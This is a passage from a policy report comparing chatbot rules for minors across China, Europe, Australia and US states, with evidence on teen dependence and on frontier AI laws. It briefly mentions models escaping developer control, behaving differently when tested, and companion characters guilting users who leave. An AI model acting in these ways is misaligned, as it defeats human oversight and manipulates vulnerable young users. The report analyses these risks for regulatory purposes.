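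As a last resort, Ofcom can seek a court order that blocks the site or cuts off its payments. According to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* (2025), this may take a long time, during which children can still open the site. Many small services therefore block users in the country themselves, as Itai Tech did in the UK and Chub AI did in Australia. The regulator gets a quick result and the company loses only one market, but children in other countries gain no protection.

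The Rome judgment makes a foreign company's position even odder. The Garante kept its right to fine Character.AI because the company had no establishment in the EU. A company without a European office is open to action by every national data protection authority, but has little there for them to seize. If it opened an office in Dublin, it would deal mainly with one authority but have more to lose.

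Some regulators have turned to people and firms they can reach. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the operator of the undressing app Clothoff, a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator also formally warned people who use such tools to exploit others' images or voices, according to Garante Privacy (2026). Australia's new powers to order such apps removed and blocked have taken effect, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, but they would not apply to a companion app run from the British Virgin Islands.

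## Do the rules help young people?

Chatbot rules could reduce young people's exposure to harmful output, make them less dependent on chatbots, or improve their wellbeing and learning. So far people have measured only exposure, by testing products. No known study has compared young people's dependence, wellbeing or school results before and after a chatbot rule took effect.

Even the tests of exposure are indirect. A reporter who poses as a 13-year-old finds out what an app will say, not how often real 13-year-olds hear it. In China, newspapers found companion apps flirting in minor mode both before and after 15 July 2026, but they tested different selections of apps, so the results can't show whether exposure fell. The nearest evidence on dependence and wellbeing comes from teenagers' own accounts, studies of people who lost an AI companion, and research on China's limits on video games.

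### What teenagers say about relying on companions

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studies 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, searched for words linked to attachment and overuse, and then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They did not verify anyone's age. Because they deliberately looked for dependence and distress, the collection shows what over-reliance is like but not how common it is.

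Some users had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people. One had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. The researchers found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress, which weakens the case for laws that rely on notices telling users a chatbot is not human. They also found characters that acted upset when a user said they would be away, behaviour that California's Adam's Law and the EU's draft KIDS Act try to stop.

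Most users who wrote about age limits did not want unlimited access. Some wanted companies to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users, but keep the features they used for comfort and creative writing. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health until they lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan. A third told a character that they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language and unwanted touching.

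### What parents want restricted

Parents in one small study wanted more than control over access. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, written by a language model. In one, a child asks about climbing on the roof to see the stars better. Most parents wanted an alert when a child raised a sensitive topic. They also wanted the chatbot to explain its refusals, ask what the child meant, use language suited to the child's age and refer the child to a person when necessary. Most existing controls only set whether, when and where a child can use the chatbot.

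Child development specialists want parents to see less of young people's chatbot conversations than parents themselves want to see. When Yu and colleagues showed real Character.AI conversations to parents and specialists, the parents judged a conversation by single events, such as one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line. The specialists looked for patterns over time and preferred to involve adults only in a crisis. They also favoured "soft stops", which steer a conversation elsewhere without an abrupt refusal. China's required alerts and usage summaries are closer to what the parents asked for, while California's crisis rule is closer to the specialists' view.

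The specialists' approach to dependence is better because a single message rarely reveals that a child is dependent. An alert triggered by the word "suicide" could catch a crisis but would miss a 13-year-old who chats happily with an AI companion for four hours every night. Neither study tested whether any of these controls makes children safer.

### What happened when companions disappeared

Taking a companion chatbot away can itself cause distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or changed a chatbot that people used for companionship. The list includes Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s. Companies made half of the changes at least partly for safety or legal reasons. For the 19 changes with enough data, the researchers used software to analyse 7.1 million Reddit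 posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used three unrelated communities, including one about films, to account for general shifts in mood.

In an average case, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10.1% when the change came, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. These increases are modest. If 20 posts in 1,000 had shown suicidal expression before, about 22 would afterwards, and the margin of error for this increase just includes no change. The differences between events were larger. Suicidal expression rose much more with changes that cut off something the relationship depended on than with other changes. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no help, such as a way to save their conversations, though that gap shrank over the following days.

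This does not show that bans harm teenagers. Do and colleagues measured the tone of forums, not anyone's health, and the tone may have changed because contented users posted less and upset ones posted more. Software trained to spot suicidal language might also have flagged arguments about the deaths that led to a restriction. The researchers found no extra effect when a change was aimed at children or other vulnerable people, but few of the changes were. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether a teenager who misses an AI companion is better off months later. A teenager who really depended on a companion would be expected to feel distress at losing it.

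No known study has followed individual teenagers through Character.AI's ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, reports anecdotal evidence that some still get in by giving a false age.

The closest study for China is *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies published on the social network RedNote between April and August 2026. Some users moved their companions to other apps or tried to rebuild them on their own computers. Many found that saved conversations did not bring back the same character. The study does not separate minors from adults or estimate how common each reaction was. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and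 cried for days after losing him. These accounts show that the withdrawals hurt some people, but not whether the Measures helped the minors they were meant to protect.

### China's limits on video games

China has restricted minors' gaming for much longer, so researchers have had time to study the effects. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for up to 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday. The 2021 rules cut this to an hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

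*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested China's 2019 limits with records from Unity, whose software many game developers use. The records covered about seven billion hours of play in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the limits began. Play counted as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days a week. The share of player profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% before the limits to 0.88% after. Several countries without such limits saw similar or larger rises, so the researchers did not conclude that the policy had backfired. They also found no fall in heavy play after the 2021 limits.

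The study's records do not include players' ages, a serious weakness that Zendle and colleagues acknowledge. Tencent, China's largest games company, said that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in the Unity data, halving minors' play would have reduced the total by only about 3%, and a small rise among adults would have hidden it. Unity's records also come mostly from smaller developers, which may have followed the rules less closely than Tencent did. The study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy play overall in that part of the market, but weak evidence about their effect on children.

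Later studies asked young people directly. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed children who had played at least two hours a day before the 2021 limits. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also covered lighter players. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed rural pupils for a year. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare minors with slightly older pupils.

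| Study | Who | Result after the 2021 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2024) | 430 heavy players aged 9–18 | 14% used a relative's identity, 3% rented an account, 59% turned to short videos |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | 2,715 pupils, average age about 11 | Daily play fell from 60 to 44 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues | 459 rural pupils, average age 14 | Weekly play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those who scored as addicted to their phones |
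| Wang | Pupils aged 16–19 in a national survey | Less gaming and internet use; no detectable gain in grades or study time |

Wang's study is the most convincing because it has a comparison group. It compares changes among 16- and 17-year-olds with changes among pupils of 18 and 19, who lived through the same pandemic and school system but were free to play. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang put the fall in minors' internet use at about 56 minutes a day, or 21%. The share of high-school pupils who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58%. Wang found no robust effect on exam results for about 19,000 final-year pupils in one city. Wang also found signs of slightly lower mental wellbeing, but calls them only suggestive.

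The other three studies are easier to misread. The rural pupils who had scored as addicted improved sharply, to below the cut-off for addiction, but people picked for an extreme score usually score closer to average the next time, whatever the policy. The other pupils barely changed. Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that 93.6% of pupils complied, yet 44 minutes of gaming a day is well above the average of about 26 that the rules allow in a normal week. Offline games, which the rules do not cover, may explain part of the gap. Surveys that Wang cites suggest that about a third of minors had used a parent's account.

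Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found some improvement in problematic internet use and distress, but warned that growing older and school holidays may explain it. A government-run industry body was less cautious. It declared minors' gaming addiction "basically resolved" because more than 75% of young players now played for under three hours a week, according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). The figure had been about 68% a year earlier, so most young players were already under that limit.

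### What carries over to chatbots

Cutting screen time does not by itself improve grades or wellbeing, which is the most useful lesson from limits on gaming. Children who could not play often watched short videos instead. California's two-hour daily limit and the breaks planned in the UK are the chatbot rules most like the gaming limits, so they may well reduce use without making children happier. Children are also likely to get around chatbot rules with borrowed identities, as many young gamers did. One pupil used her family's identity numbers to keep several companion accounts. Some children may move from large, careful companies to small ones that check less.

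Enforcement will probably be harder for chatbots than for games, because chatbots have no equivalent of the national system that checks gamers' identities. Time limits also have a bigger downside for chatbots, since an hour less with a general assistant may mean an hour less of homework help.

But the gaming studies provide little evidence about bans on particular behaviour. Any harm from a game usually comes from the time it takes up, while a chatbot can give dangerous advice about suicide in ten minutes. Wang's finding on grades therefore gives no reason to doubt that blocking such advice, or sexual role play, would protect children. Users may also be more attached to AI companions than to games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite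 game character, app or car. Only losing a pet seemed worse. A child cut off from a companion may therefore react more strongly than one cut off from a game.

### The case against broad bans

Opponents of broad bans argue that isolated teenagers would lose support and information. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues collected, users described trying out pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and practising how to tell someone they liked them. Sexually diverse teenagers in Australia were more likely to use companions. This evidence shows that some teenagers value companions, but not that they would have coped worse without them.

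How much young people lose from a ban depends on how broad it is. A 15-year-old in China who is barred from using a virtual boyfriend can still ask a general assistant about sexuality or panic attacks, although China limits what any service may say. A minimum age for all chatbots would remove that source as well. The argument that bans cut young people off from information is therefore strong against a ban on general assistants but fairly weak against a ban on romantic characters. The argument that bans take away support is harder to dismiss, because a character that remembers a user for months offers something that an assistant without that memory doesn't.

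Opponents also appeal to children's rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to seek and receive information, to have their privacy protected and to have adults take their views seriously. Most of the governments compared here have ratified it, but the United States has not. The Convention allows limits on expression that are set by law and necessary for purposes such as protecting health. A ban on sexual role play would be easier to justify as necessary than a ban on every chatbot. Age checks put privacy at risk, and so do rules that show parents a child's conversations. A narrower ban does not remove the second risk, so for a 17-year-old, alerting parents only in a crisis is easier to defend than sending them routine summaries.

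Children themselves disagree about bans, and many who answered the UK consultation wanted a minimum age for chatbots.

### The case for bans

The Convention also requires states to protect children from abuse and to give weight to their best interests. Supporters of bans argue that harm falls on those least able to judge a chatbot's behaviour. The evidence fits this argument but does not prove it, since no one has measured whether the same companion chatbot does more harm to a 14-year-old than to a lonely adult. The Reddit posts do show that young users can understand what a chatbot is and still feel obliged to it.

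Supporters argue more convincingly that partial safeguards have failed, as testers found with ChatGPT's teenage version and China's minor modes. Removing a romantic character is easier to get right than adding a filter, which has to judge every sentence of a long conversation.

But a ban for minors depends on the same age checks as a minor mode, and a child who gets past them reaches the adult product with no protection. The only way to avoid this problem is to remove the feature for everyone, as Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao did, but then adults lose it too. Bans on romantic characters are therefore worth having in addition to safer design for all users, including those a company believes to be adults.

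How a company introduces a ban also matters. Some teenagers who wrote about losing access asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, and Do and colleagues found more loneliness where companies offered no help with the change. Doubao only pointed its users to another companion app, but a teenager who had relied on a character for support would have needed a person to turn to.

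## What do these rules show about governments' capacity to regulate AI more widely?

Regulatory capacity is a government's practical ability to write workable rules, see what companies do and make them change it. Chatbots used by children are a good case for comparison because governments in China, Europe, Australia and the United States have dealt with roughly the same product at roughly the same time. The table uses six tests of regulatory capacity. The entries are judgements based on the record so far, and companies often had more than one reason to act.

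| Test | China | EU | UK | Australia | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: how soon does a rule apply? | Under seven months after the draft | Chatbot rules proposed, probably years away | Powers since April 2026, no chatbot rules yet | About 20 months for the codes; wider duty around the end of 2027 | First laws within about six months of passage; stricter ones in 2027 |
| Line: is it clear which products the rule covers? | Clear for companion apps, vague for assistants | Depends on sharing and search | Depends on sharing, search and pornography | Clear, but based on content | Broad, with some doubt about assistants |
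| Sight: can officials see inside companies? | Reports that companies write | Risk assessments by the largest services | Information requests, which some providers ignore | Legal notices and annual reports | Audits of large companies in California by 2029 |
| Reach: can officials act against providers abroad? | Through app stores; coverage of foreign apps disputed | Fines that are hard to collect | Blocking, through a court | Through app stores, search engines and model hosts | Most large providers are at home |
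| Change: do products change? | Yes at the largest companies, less at companion apps | Yes after Italy's 2023 orders; too early for newer rules | Little so far | Three of four companion services cut access, not only because of the rules | Yes, mostly after lawsuits |
| Restraint: do useful features survive? | Adults lost tutors and work assistants | Too early to say | Plans keep assistants open to children | Mostly, though one service left the country | Mostly so far |

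### Speed

China moved fastest, partly because its regulators write general requirements and leave the definitions and test methods to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan point out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and the matching standard took effect on the same day in September 2025. But two weeks after the Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services took effect, officials were still listing the supporting standards as future work. Companies therefore had to guess where emotional interaction begins, which probably helps explain why the largest ones were so cautious.

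California also moved quickly, but it did so by passing a modest law and then replacing it. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules, traces how the first law, SB 243, was narrowed before it passed. The original version, from January 2025, would have stopped chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify government intervention. Business groups opposed a requirement for outside audits, which they said would be expensive and might not make anyone safer. Legislators dropped both provisions, but audits returned in SB 1119, which the governor signed 11 months after SB 243. Basic protections were in force in the meantime.

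The EU and the UK have been slower. But the UK's new powers let ministers write detailed rules without another Act of Parliament, so future changes there could come much faster than the first one has.

### Drawing a line around the product

Small differences in wording decide whether a law covers the most popular chatbots. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the Australian code for chatbots, the first New York and California laws, and OpenAI's own policies. New York's 2025 law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California exempts a tool only if it is "used only for" those purposes. ChatGPT is clearly not exempt in California, but it is uncertain whether New York's 2025 law exempts it. The paper argues that laws everywhere should cover general assistants, because several of the worst known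 cases involved them.

Australia's codes regulate chatbots according to whether they can produce restricted material, which anyone can test by requesting it. But this test doesn't detect whether users become attached to a chatbot. British and EU law regulates products according to how they share content or search the web, which has little to do with either danger.

New York's second law and the EU's draft KIDS Act largely stop separating companions from assistants and regulate how any chatbot behaves with a minor. This approach looks more durable, though neither set of rules applies yet. Just Security explains that product categories are difficult to use because a writing assistant can become a confidant and a study bot can become a friend. The drawback of dropping the categories is that rules written for companion chatbots also apply to homework help.

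### Seeing inside companies

Journalists, parents and independent testers have uncovered most of what the public knows about how chatbots behave with children. The main exception is eSafety's notices to four companion services. According to Fraser and colleagues, the Australian code also makes providers submit annual compliance reports, accept complaints and appoint safety staff. But companies write these reports themselves, as they do in China, and reporting could become a formality.

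Some official figures will provide little useful information. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well or that many of its users are distressed, and the count excludes distressed users whom the chatbot failed to detect.

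California's audits should show more, though legislators weakened them. Earlier versions of SB 1119, summarised by CalMatters, would have sent every full audit report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on the findings. Under the final law, the attorney general gets only a summary and needs a reason to request the full report. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had predicted major annual costs for the public report, which may be one reason legislators dropped it.

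Finding competent auditors is another problem. A business coalition led by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued in April 2026 that the market for AI audits was not yet sufficient and that auditors would have to imagine how a child of a similar age would react to a chatbot. Its members had an interest in fewer audits, but the second objection is fair. It is far easier to check whether a one-hour limit works than whether a conversation would severely harm a reasonable 13-year-old.

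### Reaching providers abroad

Australia has gone furthest in using gatekeepers. Besides app stores and search engines, its code covers the sites from which developers download AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. According to Fraser and colleagues, these sites must handle complaints, report to eSafety and enforce terms that require customers to obey Australian law. A small AI companion company with no Australian office may ignore a regulator, but it would find it harder to operate without access to a model.

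Many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, an advantage that other governments can't copy. California's record therefore provides little evidence of what a smaller or more distant government could achieve.

### Changing products without removing too much

The last two tests often conflict. China changed its largest assistants within weeks, but people who had built harmless characters lost them, and Qwen and Doubao users had only about ten days' notice. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with proper warning. Companion companies have so far failed to do this.

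Some governments considered the danger of removing too much access before they legislated. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 for this reason, and British ministers decided against a minimum age for general assistants because children use them to learn.

How much of a feature a company removes probably depends on how much money the feature earns, as the contrast between Doubao and Xingye suggests. If that pattern holds, the safer version of a product will tend to disappear under vague rules while the riskier one stays available, unless officials write clear exemptions for large assistants and inspect small apps.

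### Filing before launch or enforcement afterwards

Just Security describes two designs in these laws. China requires safety assessments, filings and app-store checks around the time of launch. California and New York impose duties that officials or injured users can enforce once a product is on the market. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Chinese companies have to file reports but don't need official approval to launch.

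The argument for acting early is that it makes someone consider the risks before a child is hurt. Under the American approach, deeper harm may go unnoticed until a family sues. But early duties can push companies into hasty decisions, and if users then move to small apps that ignore the rules, officials again have to look for harm after it happens. Newspaper tests in August 2026 support that worry, since most of the apps tested let anyone dismiss the prompt to turn on minor mode. They are not a full test of the Chinese design, because some older apps may not have had to file an assessment yet.

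Just Security recommends that American law, preferably federal, treat emotional dependence as a separate risk for users of all ages and require companies to design against it. It does not recommend copying China, whose politics and approach to speech are too different.

Singer and Sheehan describe a choice between prescription and liability. China's rules tell companies which safeguards to build, while California lets companies choose their methods but makes them pay damages if things go wrong. Nobody has tested either approach at scale. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and technical rules for larger threats.

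The chatbot cases support only part of that suggestion. Character.AI and OpenAI made changes soon after lawsuits over suicides. Dependence also harms individuals over time, but it is a weak basis for a lawsuit because California's new law requires proof of serious emotional distress. Liability seems to suit harms that end in a visible crisis, while other harms may need design rules.

Australia falls between the two designs. Before anyone complains, a company must assess how likely its chatbot is to produce restricted material. It must check ages if the risk is high, but may choose between age checks and safeguards on the output if the risk is medium. eSafety can then use legal notices to find out what the company did. Fraser and colleagues call this the most balanced of the approaches they studied, because the industry supplies expertise and the regulator can enforce the result. They acknowledge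 that close contact between companies and the regulator makes regulatory capture easier. One of them, Raffaele Ciriello, holds an honorary advisory position with eSafety, though they also criticise the code for neglecting harmful relationships.

California's SB 1119 also moves the state towards the middle. Companies must assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot, and large ones must later pay an outside auditor. The main difference from Australia is that private auditors do the checking rather than a regulator. They cost the state less than a large regulator, but they depend on the companies for their income.

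Fraser and colleagues want an open-ended duty of care, broader than any of these laws, that reflects the power companies gain when people become attached to their products. Companies could not satisfy it just by following a list of specific rules. Fraser and colleagues cite the UK as a warning, because it tried to create a broad duty but ended up with detailed rules that protect companies that follow them. SB 1119 also became narrower. An earlier version would have banned chatbots that pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor, but the final law has no such general duty. Australia's Digital Duty of Care, passed after the paper appeared, comes closest to the proposal. Whether it stays open-ended will depend on eSafety's guidelines and on whether courts accept compliance with them as sufficient.

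### What the laws on the most capable models demand

A separate group of laws covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These laws mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

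| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Attorney general |
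| New York RAISE Act | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new oversight office |

None of these laws requires a company to obtain approval before it releases a model. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that most of the required disclosures come from the developers themselves. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to consider mandatory outside verification, auditors based inside companies, and emergency shutdown powers. The state published its next steps on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these plans are not law.

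### Why success with chatbots may not carry over

Child protection has political advantages that frontier safety lacks. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine gave legislators identifiable victims, and the California Senate's final vote on SB 1119 was 39 to 0, according to GovBuddy. By contrast, SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, passed both chambers but was vetoed by Newsom. It would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly. At the federal level, Trump's executive order against state AI laws called for leaving child safety rules alone, while Moses expects federal opposition to any binding frontier standard.

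Outsiders can also test for harm to children more easily than for some other AI risks. A reporter posing as a 13-year-old can find out within minutes whether a chatbot character will flirt with them. Checking whether a model could help make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, takes specialist knowledge and often the company's cooperation. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders can try it.

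Holding back a leading model would also hurt a frontier company's core business, whereas Doubao could delete its characters and remain China's most popular assistant. A frontier company would therefore probably resist much harder. This is an inference, since no government in this comparison has yet used its frontier law to force a company to hold back a model.

Early experience with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, gives some reason to doubt governments' capacity to regulate AI more widely. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover an OpenAI hacking incident. The law's definition of a critical incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. The law's whistleblower protections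 also have gaps because late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

### Why the institutions may carry over

Child safety rules and wider AI regulation increasingly share the same oversight systems. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, from 2029. SB 1119 contains two versions of its clause on child safety audits, one of which applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 is now law, so that version should apply. It omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because the register will have its own. Auditors of companion chatbots could therefore work under the same rules as auditors of frontier models.

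The enforcers also overlap. The attorneys general of California and New York enforce both kinds of law, and the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models as well as chatbots built on them by the same company. California's child safety audits and the main duties in both states' frontier laws all apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Staff who learn to read a company's risk assessment under one kind of law should be better at reading it under the other.

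Regulators could also apply lessons from frontier safety to child protection. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a year before California's deadline for the first child safety audits. In China, one set of officials is working on several kinds of AI at once. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes three developments in July 2026, on AI ethics, agents that act with little supervision, and anthropomorphic services. She sees in all three a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules.

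Much depends on how officials use these powers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, that the state's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

Failures in regulating young people's access to AI probably carry over to wider AI regulation more reliably than successes do. If officials can't tell whether a minor mode works, which a newspaper can check in an afternoon, they will struggle to judge a developer's claims about a much less visible danger. The difficulty of finding small companies abroad is an exception, because only a few large companies build frontier models. But that problem returns when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run it. Australia's rule for the sites that host such models was written to keep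 harmful material away from children, and it is one of the few tools in this comparison that could also help regulate AI more widely.
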